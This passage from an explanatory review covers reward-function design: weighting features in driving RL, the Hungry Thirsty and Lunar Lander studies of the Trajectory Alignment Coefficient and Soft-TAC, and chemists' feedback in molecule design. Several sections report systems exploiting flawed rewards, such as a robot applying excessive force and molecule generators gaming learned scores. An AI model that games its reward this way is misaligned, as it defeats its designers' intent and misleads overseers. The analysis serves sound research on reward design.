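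Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.) Even under the other two, driving earned more than parking if the car went more than about a kilometre between crashes in one case, and 110 metres in the other. By the researchers' rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 kilometres between crashes. Under the CARLA reward, 2,000 successful one-kilometre trips earn about 2 million, so the weight on damage would have to be about −2 million for parking to earn more than driving like that teenager.

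If the penalty for crashing is heavy from the start, a policy may learn never to move, because it crashes constantly early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

An engineer who avoids this trap still has to decide how many metres of progress make up for a dented door. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every feature in money, so that the engineer can add them without inventing weights. Whitfill and Slocum collected similar prices from labellers, and official figures already exist for some outcomes. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $11.6 million.

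### Tuning by trial and error

Most engineers choose reward weights by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning specialists and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

The same researchers then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design rewards for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. A creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It grows hungry whenever it stops eating, has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and cannot eat while thirsty. The goal is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination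 of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They knew the goal exactly and had no domain expert to misunderstand, so any failure came from translating the goal into numbers.

Even so, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most had scored each state by how good they thought it was. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under these seemingly sensible rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

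Training maximises the sum of the rewards. A creature that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty about 90% of the time, so it earns roughly 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the walk there earns about 2.7, and the creature can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty again, earning 10. It loses 9 on the walk back because it is hungry and thirsty. The trip therefore earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, which is less than it would earn by continuing to drink. On most trips, the creature would earn even less because it would become thirsty before reaching the food. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants weighed states against one another, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

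Watching the trained policy does not reliably expose such errors, because its behaviour also depends on how it was trained. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted a function that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One submitted a function that scored about 1,000 with one algorithm, after trying another that scored about 138,000 with the same algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well policies trained on them performed. When they changed a single setting of the learning algorithm, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. An engineer who sees bad behaviour may therefore change weights that were right.

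Weights can also work only in the situations an engineer tried. In Hungry Thirsty, 83% of the submitted functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed treating a handwritten reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the system allows for other goals that fit the same evidence and acts cautiously. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the system inferred from these what the underlying reward might be.

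Language models can now run the whole reward-design loop. A model writes several reward functions as code, a computer trains a policy on each, and the model revises the function whose policy was most successful. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that rewards designed this way typically far surpass human-written ones. In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button, and the resulting policies succeeded 0% to 89% of the time. Most of these functions are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Automation makes the search much faster, but the search still depends on a measure of success and on the features the model includes.

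### When no weights can work

Suppose an engineer scores answers about childhood fever by three features: how many warning signs they list, whether they recommend fluids, and how easy they are to read. Two answers are identical on all three, but only answer A asks how old the child is. The difference between their rewards is

r(A) − r(B) = w1 × 0 + w2 × 0 + w3 × 0 = 0

whatever the weights are. A physician who always chooses A is perfectly consistent, yet the engineer could tune the weights for a year without matching her choice. The only remedy is to add a feature for asking the child's age.

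Knox and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward includes progress but not the passenger's experience. Such a car may learn to accelerate and brake violently because the reward has no penalty for doing so. They cite earlier work on AI safety for the point that leaving a feature out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

A feature can also be present but measured in a way that hides what matters. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route the car completes. One taxi service might always drop its passengers exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, so no weight on progress can rank one above the other, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

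Adding features up causes another problem when an expert cares about a combination of them. Suppose a trip is good only if the car arrives and hits nothing, and all other trips are equally bad. The two features are arriving and avoiding collisions, each equal to 1 or 0. A trip where the car arrives after a collision must score the same as one where it collides and never arrives, so the weight on arriving must be 0. The weight on avoiding collisions must be 0 for the same reason, so the good trip also scores 0. The engineer needs a third feature that equals 1 only when both conditions hold.

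Engineers sometimes also add the wrong features. In at least 13 of the 19 driving papers, they rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes applies even when the car is moving away from an erratic driver. A driving instructor might mention such habits when an engineer asks what good drivers do, so the engineer has to find out which ones matter in themselves.

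An expert can ask for a missing feature only after noticing its effects. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see on video. When two of the researchers rated clips of assistance tasks like this one for success, their ratings correlated only weakly with the standard scores (0.36, compared with 0.78 for tasks such as pressing buttons). Two raters are very few, but a nurse shown only the clips could easily have approved the scratching too, so she would also need to see the force readings.

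### Comparing a reward function with an expert's choices

Engineers need a way to check a reward function against an expert's judgement without training a policy each time. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed one. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt at a task. The expert compares pairs of trajectories, and a computer calculates the return of each under the engineer's reward function. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) measures how well the two orders match:

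TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in which the expert's choice has the higher return, and Q is the number in which it has the lower return. X is the number of pairs that are tied only in their returns, and Y is the number that only the expert considers equal. The result runs from −1, when every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, when every pair is in the right order.

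If 15 pairs include 12 agreements, 3 disagreements and no ties, both factors under the root are 15 and the coefficient is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. When a missing feature leaves two trajectories with equal returns, that pair is a tie. If the reward function orders the other 14 pairs correctly, the coefficient is 14 / √(15 × 14), or 0.97, and changing the weights cannot raise it to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the measure with four driving outcomes. A successful trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth outcome is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The gamble therefore ranks above parking, but most people would rather park. The other five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The error here is in the weights, and an engineer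 can correct it by lowering the return of a crash below −90.

The coefficient does not change if an engineer multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. If the compared trajectories start from the same situation, it also does not change when an engineer adds a reward for moving towards a goal and subtracts it if the policy retreats, as engineers often do to speed up training. This is useful because neither change alters which policy is best.

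However, the coefficient weights every pair equally. If a reward function orders 14 of 15 pairs correctly and misorders only one involving a fatal crash, it scores (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87, the same as if its one error concerned a slightly bumpy landing. Whitfill and Slocum described this same weakness in ordinal feedback.

### Choosing between finished reward functions

In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. For each pair, they tried to pick the function that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, which came with video clips. Each participant worked under three conditions.

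| What participants saw | Chose the better function | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a chart of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of participants did no better than chance, even though the ranking and clips contained all the information they needed. Three others chose correctly every time. Some participants said that working through the trajectories by hand, which the coefficient made unnecessary, was slow and tedious.

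The task favoured the coefficient in several ways. Muslimani and colleagues had no human expert, so they generated the ranking from the game's own measure of success, which also determined which answer was correct. The "expert" was therefore never inconsistent or mistaken. Most choices were also between a reward function that trained fairly successful policies and one that trained almost useless ones. Participants chose faster on average with the coefficient, but the differences were not statistically significant, and a real expert would first have had to spend time on the ranking.

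The study suggests that an expert may need to rank only a few trajectories. When the researchers calculated the coefficient for 54 reward functions from 12 trajectories, the results had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 trajectories. However, they had deliberately chosen trajectories of varied quality, and the game is simple.

### Tuning eight weights for a lander

Choosing between two reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (January 2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps engineers set weights from scratch. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight features: changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact; use of the side and main engines; crashing; and landing safely.

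One of the researchers acted as the domain expert, watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better attempt in each. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, received 15 of these pairs, picked at random. They adjusted the eight weights until they were satisfied. After every change, they all saw the new returns for both attempts in each pair, so they could check which pairs were in the right order. Six participants also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final weights and tested them on 125 landings.

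The average landing success was 0.63 (standard error 0.18) with the coefficient and 0.20 (standard error 0.20) without it. People with the coefficient made about 44 adjustments on average, compared with about 50 for the others, and reported about 30% less mental workload. The individual results are more informative than these averages.

| Group | TAC of final weights | Landing success | Adjustments |
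|---|---|---|---|
| Without TAC | 0.24 | 0 | 79 |
| Without TAC | 0.41 | 0 | 54 |
| Without TAC | 0.61 | 0 | 21 |
| Without TAC | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| Without TAC | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0 | 16 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |

The three lowest coefficients belong to people whose weights rewarded crashing or flying away from the pad. Two of them probably got the sign wrong. The feature measures the change in distance to the pad, so rewarding an approach requires a negative weight. The coefficient detects gross errors like these well, although one of the three people could see it on the screen and still submitted the weights.

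Above that level, the coefficient predicts success less reliably. The participant with a coefficient of 0.68 and no successful landings had chosen almost the same weights as the participant with 0.62 and a perfect record. Both gave −1 for distance, 1 for leg contact, −10 for a crash and 10 for a safe landing. The unsuccessful participant also subtracted 0.1 per step for each running engine and penalised tilt more heavily. With both engines on, the lander would lose 20 points in 100 steps, twice the reward for landing. This may be the same mistake as in Hungry Thirsty, though the other differences could also have mattered.

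The expert's choices may explain why the less successful weights scored higher. When both attempts in a pair failed, the expert preferred a quick crash that saved fuel to a long hover before an inevitable crash. A penalty for using the engines would help match these choices, but it would also make landing less worthwhile.

The participant with a coefficient of 0.73 set every weight to zero except the one for landing safely. That is close to the actual goal, but a policy early in training almost never lands safely by accident, so it has little to learn from. The coefficient measures whether a reward function ranks behaviour correctly, not how easy the function is to learn from.

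The evidence that the coefficient helps is weak, because the groups had only five and six people. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. One more success in the control group would have made the result much less striking. The participants also could not ask the expert why one landing was better than another. An engineer on a real project usually can, and might learn more from the answer than from a number.

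Fifteen pairs are also few for eight weights. Even if someone labelled the 15 pairs by tossing a coin, there would be about a 60% chance that some set of eight weights matched every label, provided the pairs differed in unrelated ways. A perfect coefficient on so few pairs therefore wouldn't prove that the engineer had found what the expert cared about. It's safer to set aside some of the expert's choices during tuning and test the weights on them afterwards.

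Muslimani and colleagues also assumed that the eight features were sufficient to describe the task. This was reasonable for Lunar Lander, where the simulator's default weights for these features led to successful landings every time. But the study therefore tested only whether engineers can find good weights, not whether they can discover that a feature is missing.

### Learning the weights with Soft-TAC

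Since people needed dozens of adjustments even with the coefficient, the researchers also had a computer find the weights. The difficulty is that the coefficient moves in jumps. A small change to a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the computer can't tell whether it is getting closer. *Soft-TAC* replaces the jumps with a smooth curve. For each pair, the penalty is

1 − tanh(α × gap)

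where the gap is the return of the expert's choice minus the return of the other trajectory. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and α sets how steep the curve is. The penalty is close to 0 when the expert's choice is far ahead, 1 when the two are level and close to 2 when it is far behind.

The penalty in ordinary Bradley–Terry training has no such ceiling. Suppose the return of the expert's choice is 5 lower than the alternative's, and α is 1, as in the experiments. The Bradley–Terry penalty is about 5, and its gradient with respect to the returns is 99% of the maximum. Under Soft-TAC, the penalty is nearly 2 and the gradient is about 0.0002, so the pair has almost no effect on training, which mainly affects pairs that it can still correct.

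Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems about Soft-TAC with an infinitely steep curve. If the labels contain no errors, the best reward functions are exactly those that order every pair as the expert did. If each label is more likely to be right than wrong, random errors do not change which reward function is best. Both theorems assume that some available reward function can match all the correct labels, which is false when a feature is missing. The experiments also used a much less steep curve.

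On Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC had a landing success of 0.70 and Bradley–Terry training had 0.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Soft-TAC did about as well as the people who had the coefficient and significantly better than those who didn't, but it learned from all 148 pairs, while the people saw only 15.

The researchers then dropped handmade features and trained neural networks on two simulated robots, using ratings from six or seven people. For Reacher, an arm that has to reach a target, the average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with Bradley–Terry training. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the averages were 1,011 and 991. Neither difference was statistically significant, and policies trained on the true rewards scored far higher, at −3.5 and 2,540. The networks recovered only part of the true reward, although a neural network can in principle discover a feature that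 no engineer thought of.

The clearest gains came in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. To teach fast driving, the researchers used 1,429 pairs, automatically labeled to prefer the shorter lap time, and learned a single weight for progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised this weight to 7, while Bradley–Terry training reached only 0.5 because of a few pairs that didn't fit. Laps averaged 271 seconds with Soft-TAC, 276 with the default reward and 278 with Bradley–Terry.

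For driving style, experts ranked races they had watched from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 pairs. Soft-TAC learned a large reward for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions from the aggressive preferences, and the reverse from the timid ones. The aggressive policy attempted more overtaking, collided more often and finished higher than the timid one. This is good evidence that a modest number of comparisons can convey a style. But the engineers had already decided that style would depend only on the weights for overtaking and collisions, and had fixed the rest. Some researchers argue that engineers should not choose such trade-offs at all, as a later section discusses.

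Like KTO, Soft-TAC may ignore an expert's judgement that is correct but hard to fit. Muslimani and colleagues point out that a pair may be impossible to fit because a person made a mistake or because the features leave out something the person saw. Soft-TAC treats both cases alike, but an engineer should ignore the mistake and add the missing feature. The engineer can guard against this problem by listing the pairs that the finished reward function gets badly wrong and asking the expert what she saw in them.

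## Chemists' feedback and scoring functions in drug design

An engineer who tunes the reward for a simulated lander can soon see whether it lands. Checking a new drug molecule is slow and expensive because somebody has to make it and test it in a laboratory. Until then, a program that searches for drugs can judge molecules only by its scoring function, and the chemists who know what a good molecule looks like often struggle to write that function.

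### How a computer searches for molecules

Several research groups have worked with REINVENT, an open-source program for designing molecules. It uses a neural network that generates molecules as text, in a notation where ethanol is "CCO". The network first learns what plausible molecules look like from a database of known compounds. It then generates new ones in batches, and a scoring function gives each a number between 0 and 1. Further training makes the network more likely to generate high-scoring molecules, while keeping it fairly close to what it learned from known compounds. In reinforcement learning terms, the network is the policy and the scoring function is its reward function.

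A drug has to bind to its target, dissolve, do no serious harm and last long enough in the body to work, and a laboratory has to be able to make it. These demands can conflict. For example, a project may need a molecule to be both more soluble and more stable in the body, but improving solubility can reduce stability (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022, *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*).

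To combine such properties, a program calculates or predicts each one and converts it into a *desirability* between 0 and 1. For molecular weight, the desirability might be close to 1 between 300 and 500 and fall smoothly towards 0 on either side. REINVENT can then take a weighted average of the desirabilities or a weighted product:

S(x) = (d1^w1 × d2^w2 × …)^(1 / (w1 + w2 + …))

Here x is the molecule, each d is a desirability and each w is its weight. If two properties have equal weights and desirabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the product gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while the average gives 0.5. The product penalizes a single bad property more, and a desirability of 0 brings the score to 0. That suits drug design, where strong binding doesn't make up for toxicity. But the score is 0.3 whichever property is the bad one.

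### Why chemists find these functions hard to write

An experienced medicinal chemist judges a molecule as a whole from a drawing, and much of the knowledge she uses is tacit. According to *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an essay on chemistry and language models, she asks whether anyone could make the molecule affordably, whether the body would break it down in a manageable way, whether its mechanism makes biological sense and whether it is new enough to patent.

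In *Metis*, Menke, Nahal and colleagues (2024) explain why chemists can struggle with scoring functions. They may not know the calculated quantities used in these functions, and their training hasn't taught them to see a molecule as a sum of separate properties. As a result, the functions they write tend to produce molecules they don't want and must then filter out by hand.

The usual remedy is the same trial and error that engineers use for driving rewards. A chemist looks at a batch of molecules, adjusts the function and runs the program again. Sundin and colleagues note that even after automatic filtering, a batch contains hundreds or thousands of molecules, about ten times as many as a person can review. If an AI engineer makes the adjustments, misunderstandings can also arise. In *FRAGMENTA*, Suzuki, LaBarbera and colleagues (2025) write that chemists' intended criteria often get lost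 this way, and that many systems resort to coarse signals such as binary preferences.

Language models can do the programming for chemists, but the resulting reward function can still have missing features. *Large language models open new way of AI-assisted molecule design for chemists* introduces ChatChemTS, which writes the reward function after a conversation with the chemist. In one demonstration, it helped design molecules that block EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. The resulting molecule lacked the structures that such drugs commonly use to bind this kind of protein. The reward function did not include those structures, and ChatChemTS did not support rewarding similarity to them.

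Chemists' preferences also change during a project. van den Broek, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, argue that what makes a molecule attractive depends on the latest data and the project's current priorities. They also warn that a search can "cheat" a scoring function, especially when a prediction is a poor substitute for a laboratory result. *Docking*, a quick and rough calculation of how well a molecule fits into a protein, is a common source of this problem. In September 2025 they judged that generative AI had yet to show clear and consistent value in actual drug discovery, and they called for more feedback from experienced chemists.

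### Learning acceptable ranges from good-or-bad answers

Sundin and colleagues wanted to spare chemists the manual tuning. In their method, a chemist names the properties that matter, gives their weights and guesses an acceptable range for each. The program then shows her one molecule at a time, and she marks it as good or not good. The program infers her actual ranges from these ratings.

The program assumes that the chemist has a scoring function in her head with the same form as S(x), and that she answers "good" with probability S(x). She would call a molecule with a score of 0.3 "good" three times out of ten. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the program has to combine many of them.

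It does this with Bayes' rule. The program starts from the chemist's guesses and treats limits close to them as more plausible than limits further away. After each answer, it updates the plausibility of every possible set of limits:

- after "good", new plausibility is proportional to old plausibility × S(x);
- after "not good", new plausibility is proportional to old plausibility × (1 − S(x)).

Suppose the chemist rejects a large, greasy molecule. Her limit on either size or greasiness may be stricter than she guessed, and the program starts by assigning these two explanations equal probability. The desirabilities are 0.1 for size and 0.9 for greasiness if size is the problem, and the reverse if greasiness is. The score is 0.3 in both cases, which means a 0.7 probability of rejection, so her answer doesn't change the probability of either explanation.

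The next molecule can help distinguish the two explanations. One that is just as large but less greasy would still score 0.3 if size was the problem, but 0.9 if greasiness was. If the chemist approves it, the probability of the greasiness explanation rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If she rejects it, the probability of the size explanation rises from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%.

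The program therefore needs a good way to choose which molecules to show. Always picking the one whose verdict is hardest to predict might mean the chemist spends her time on mediocre molecules. Always picking the one with the highest expected score might never reveal that her limits lie elsewhere. *Thompson sampling* is a compromise. The program draws one set of limits at random, with plausible sets more likely to come up, and shows the molecule that would score best if those limits were right. Early on, the draws differ widely, and so do the molecules. As feedback narrows the range of plausible limits, the program concentrates on molecules the chemist will probably like.

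Sundin and colleagues tested this with a simulated chemist and seven properties, including molecular weight and the number of aromatic rings, deliberately starting from poor ranges. The simulated chemist answered according to a slightly altered version of QED, a standard formula for how much a molecule resembles known drugs. The generated molecules scored higher on that formula after 110 answers, and higher still after another 110. Thompson sampling came closest to the true limits, but the quality of the generated molecules did not differ significantly between the methods of choosing which molecules to show the chemist, including random choice.

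This test was easy in one respect, because the simulated chemist's feedback depended only on the seven properties the program used. A real chemist might reject a molecule for an unstable group of atoms that none of the seven properties describes. The program would then adjust its limits on weight or solubility to fit the rejection, even though neither caused it.

The assumed link between a molecule's score and the chemist's answer is also lenient. With seven equally weighted properties, a molecule with a desirability of 0.1 on one and 1 on the other six scores 0.72. Under this assumption, the chemist would approve it almost three times out of four, but she may well reject every molecule with a fault that serious. Sundin and colleagues did not test the good-or-bad version with a real chemist, so their study doesn't show how much these assumptions matter.

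### Rating a property that has no formula

A real chemist took part in a related task, which arises when a project needs a property that no scoring component measures. The chemist rates molecules on that property alone, and the program learns to predict her ratings. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a new molecule's rating from the ratings of similar molecules and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

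The property was activity against DRD2, a dopamine receptor that antipsychotic drugs target. A model trained on a large public dataset served as the *oracle*, a stand-in for laboratory tests. When the oracle also supplied the ratings in place of a chemist, and did so without errors, fewer than 70 ratings were enough to bring the average activity of the generated molecules to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With severe random errors in the ratings, it took up to 190.

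A medicinal chemist who co-wrote the paper then rated 100 molecules from 1 to 5 in each of three sessions. Average activity rose from 0.18 to 0.52 (standard error 0.15). In the best session it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, and in another it did not improve. Each session started from a different random set of ten molecules, which affected everything the program showed afterwards. The chemist found the molecules in the best session easier to judge because more of them were active.

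An expert's feedback can thus help a lot or not at all, depending on which examples she happens to see. Sundin and colleagues set out only to show that the method can work. Three sessions with one chemist are enough for that, but they provide little evidence of how often it will work.

### Thirty-five chemists and a deliberately vague question

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, showed pairs of molecules to 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. They told the chemists to imagine an early search for a drug and asked which molecule they would rather pursue, instead of asking about separate properties. They kept the question vague to get quick decisions based on whatever the chemists' experience suggested. Over several months they collected more than 5,000 choices and trained a neural network, MolSkill, to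 score molecules so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Two pilot rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, measured how much the participants agreed. Everyone judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeated pairs to test consistency. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Kappa between a chemist's first and second judgments of the same pair averaged about 0.60 in both rounds.

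The chemists were more consistent with themselves than with one another, so some of their disagreement probably came from lasting differences in taste or experience. Choung and colleagues suspect that personal experience decided the choice when neither molecule was clearly better. But the repeated pairs came up within the same round, so the chemists may have remembered some of their answers.

In the first pilot round, the chemists also complained about pairs in which both molecules had serious problems, such as groups of atoms known to be toxic. The researchers filtered out molecules with such groups before the next round. This made the remaining choices more meaningful, but MolSkill never learned about the excluded molecules, so anyone who uses it has to apply similar filters first.

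In the main study, each pair went to only one chemist, and the researchers treated all 35 as a single judge. This let them cover many more molecules with the same number of answers. But MolSkill's score therefore blends the preferences of 35 people with different specialties and levels of seniority, and the data are of little use for separating them.

MolSkill reached an AUROC of about 0.74 on choices it had not seen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its performance was still improving when data collection ended. Its scores correlated only weakly with standard calculated properties (no correlation was above 0.4), so it had learned something that those properties leave out.

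Choung and colleagues examined four molecules that had passed Novartis's filters but scored badly on MolSkill. Some had parts that a simple rule could have caught, but most of the problems seemed to be general qualities, such as a structure that was too complex, or both too flexible and too crowded with features. Rules for such qualities are hard to write, which supports the case for learning from comparisons, although the researchers chose and interpreted the four examples themselves.

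MolSkill was less dependable as a target for optimisation. When the researchers used it to steer a generator, they found it useful to stop once the scores neared the limits of the range in the training data. Beyond that point, the generator produced odd and sometimes impossible molecules because it was exploiting the score in regions that no chemist had judged.

### A narrower question

A model can learn from far fewer expert answers when the question is more specific. In *FSscore*, Neeser, Correia and Schwaller (2023) asked only which of two molecules would be easier to make. They first trained their model on a large collection of published reactions, assuming that a reaction's product is harder to make than its ingredients. Experts then adjusted it to the kind of molecule they were working on, with as few as 20 to 50 labelled pairs.

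The researchers used the adjusted score to steer REINVENT towards molecules that target DRD2, and found 40% of the results in a commercial catalogue. They found 17% when they instead used the SA score, a common formula that penalises unusual fragments and complicated structures. Predicted binding was somewhat worse with the adjusted score. A version of FSscore trained on labels from the catalogue rather than from a chemist also did better than the SA score, so the improvement may come more from tailoring the score to these molecules than from expert judgement.

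The method did much less for PROTACs, which are large molecules made of two active parts and a linker. After training on 50 labelled pairs, the model put 57% of test pairs in the right order, up from 53%. An expert told the researchers that most PROTACs are relatively easy to make. Chemists can make the three pieces separately and then join them, so the molecules are easier to make than their size suggests. This explanation might have corrected the score better than the 50 comparisons did, but the training procedure could not use written explanations.

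### Marking the part that is wrong

Menke and colleagues built Metis, a program that lets chemists give more detailed feedback on a molecule than "like" or "dislike". A chemist clicks on atoms in a drawing of the molecule to mark a part she objects to, then picks a reason from a list or writes her own. She can also mark parts she likes, comment on properties of the whole molecule such as its size, and state whether an objection applies to all projects or only to the current one. She can also redraw the molecule to show what she wants.

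Metis can turn this feedback into a reward in two ways. One is to train a reward model on the likes and dislikes alone. The other is to build a reward function from more of what the chemist has entered:

- it adds points for each part she liked and subtracts points for each part she disliked;
- it adds points for a close resemblance to molecules she liked, half as many for molecules she "sort of" liked, and subtracts points for a close resemblance to molecules she disliked;
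- it adds points if the molecule's size lies in an acceptable range, which shifts as she comments on size.

The program adds the result to the project's existing scoring function. A marked part shows where in the molecule the problem lies, which a rejection in the method of Sundin and colleagues cannot do.

Even a precise mark needs interpretation. Ketones and amides both contain a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen, but in a ketone that carbon is attached to two other carbons, while in an amide one of its neighbours is nitrogen. A chemist who objects to a ketone will probably click only the carbon and the oxygen and forget the neighbours, because it is obvious to her that she means a ketone. If the program stored only those two atoms, it would also penalise amides, which she may want. Metis therefore stores the neighbouring atoms as well.

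Here the engineer adds knowledge that the expert left out, but the rule also sets how general every objection is. If a chemist dislikes the carbon–oxygen pair wherever it occurs, storing the neighbours makes her objection too narrow, and the program will penalise only some of the molecules she had in mind.

Menke and colleagues acknowledge that most feedback about specific problems cannot yet enter the design loop, because no program can easily measure the relevant property. If a chemist warns that a molecule will not pass through cell membranes, Metis records the warning but does not use it to guide the search. When she marks part of a molecule, the reward applies the same penalty whether she thinks that part is toxic, unstable or merely awkward to make. Yet a toxic group might rule a molecule out, while one that is awkward to make might be acceptable if the molecule is good enough.

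Menke and colleagues still consider the reasons worth collecting, because a model trained on enough of them could predict the missing properties. They demonstrated Metis on a fictitious project and did not test whether it leads to better molecules than simple likes and dislikes.

*MolVE* (Rigoni, Sperduti and Moro, 2026) presents a website where larger groups of experts can review molecules. Experts choose "Prioritize", "Borderline" or "Do Not Prioritize", tick boxes for problems with solubility, size, permeability or ease of synthesis, and can add a comment. Rigoni and colleagues rejected a 0-to-10 scale because they expected chemists and pharmacologists to use the numbers too differently. The site can show an expert the same molecule more than once, which would help to separate an expert's own inconsistency from real disagreement between experts.

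MolVE also shows a model's suggestion for each molecule. Its creators trained that model to distinguish approved drugs from computer-generated molecules that looked hard to make, and they leave training on experts' reviews to future work. Like Metis, MolVE collects experts' reasons in more detail than its models can yet use.

### A slider and a misread question

Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, used Metis to let chemists correct a model that predicts activity. They trained the model on only 240 molecules built around two basic structures, to imitate an early project with little data. REINVENT then found molecules that the model rated highly but an oracle, again a stand-in for laboratory tests, did not. Without feedback, the top molecules' average predicted activity was 0.93, compared with 0.50 according to the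 oracle.

The chemists saw molecules that the model predicted were active and moved a slider from 0% to 100% to show how strongly they agreed with the prediction. The program turned each slider position into a label and a confidence. At 40%, below the midpoint, the label was "inactive" and the confidence was 100 − 40 = 60%. When the researchers retrained the model, they weighted each label by its confidence, so hesitant answers counted for less.

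This keeps some information about certainty that a plain yes or no would lose. But under this rule the confidence never falls below 50%, so a chemist with no opinion can leave the slider at its starting position in the middle and her answer still gets half the weight of a certain one. A middle position can also mean either that the chemist doesn't know or that she is sure the molecule is a borderline case.

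To make good use of the chemists' time, the program chose molecules whose labels would most reduce its uncertainty about the most promising candidates. In each round, three chemists, who all co-wrote the paper, judged 50 molecules each. The table gives averages for the 500 molecules that scored best afterwards. A lower figure in the last column means the molecules look easier to make.

| Feedback | Predicted activity | Activity according to the oracle | Difficulty of synthesis |
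|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.50 | 3.04 |
| Chemist 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| Chemist 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 2.82 |
| Chemist 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 3.08 |

Only the third chemist clearly improved the molecules' activity. The researchers learned from talking to the chemists that the other two had misunderstood the exercise. The on-screen question was "How much would you prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder?" The first chemist, who had never worked on DRD2, took this to mean how much they liked the molecule as a starting point for a drug, and favoured molecules that were stable and easy to make. The second did not know the target either, and had not fully grasped that the question was about activity.

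The chemists' answers did contain information, because the molecules became significantly easier to make. But the program recorded every answer as a judgement about activity, so the model learned to predict activity partly from signs that a molecule would be easy to make. An engineer who saw only the slider positions would have had no reason to suspect this.

For the third chemist, the researchers reworded the question to ask how far the chemist agreed with the model's prediction that the molecule would bind to DRD2. This chemist understood the task and compared the molecules with known active ones. Nahal and colleagues attribute the better result to the clearer question. But the third chemist also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, and because only one person answered the new question, the study cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the expertise.

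The experiment also shows a limit of simulated experts. In earlier simulations, the method worked well despite large random errors in the answers, because such errors tend to cancel out. But when a chemist consistently answers a different question from the one asked, the errors bias the model in one direction, and collecting more answers increases the bias.

### Editing the function and the molecules directly

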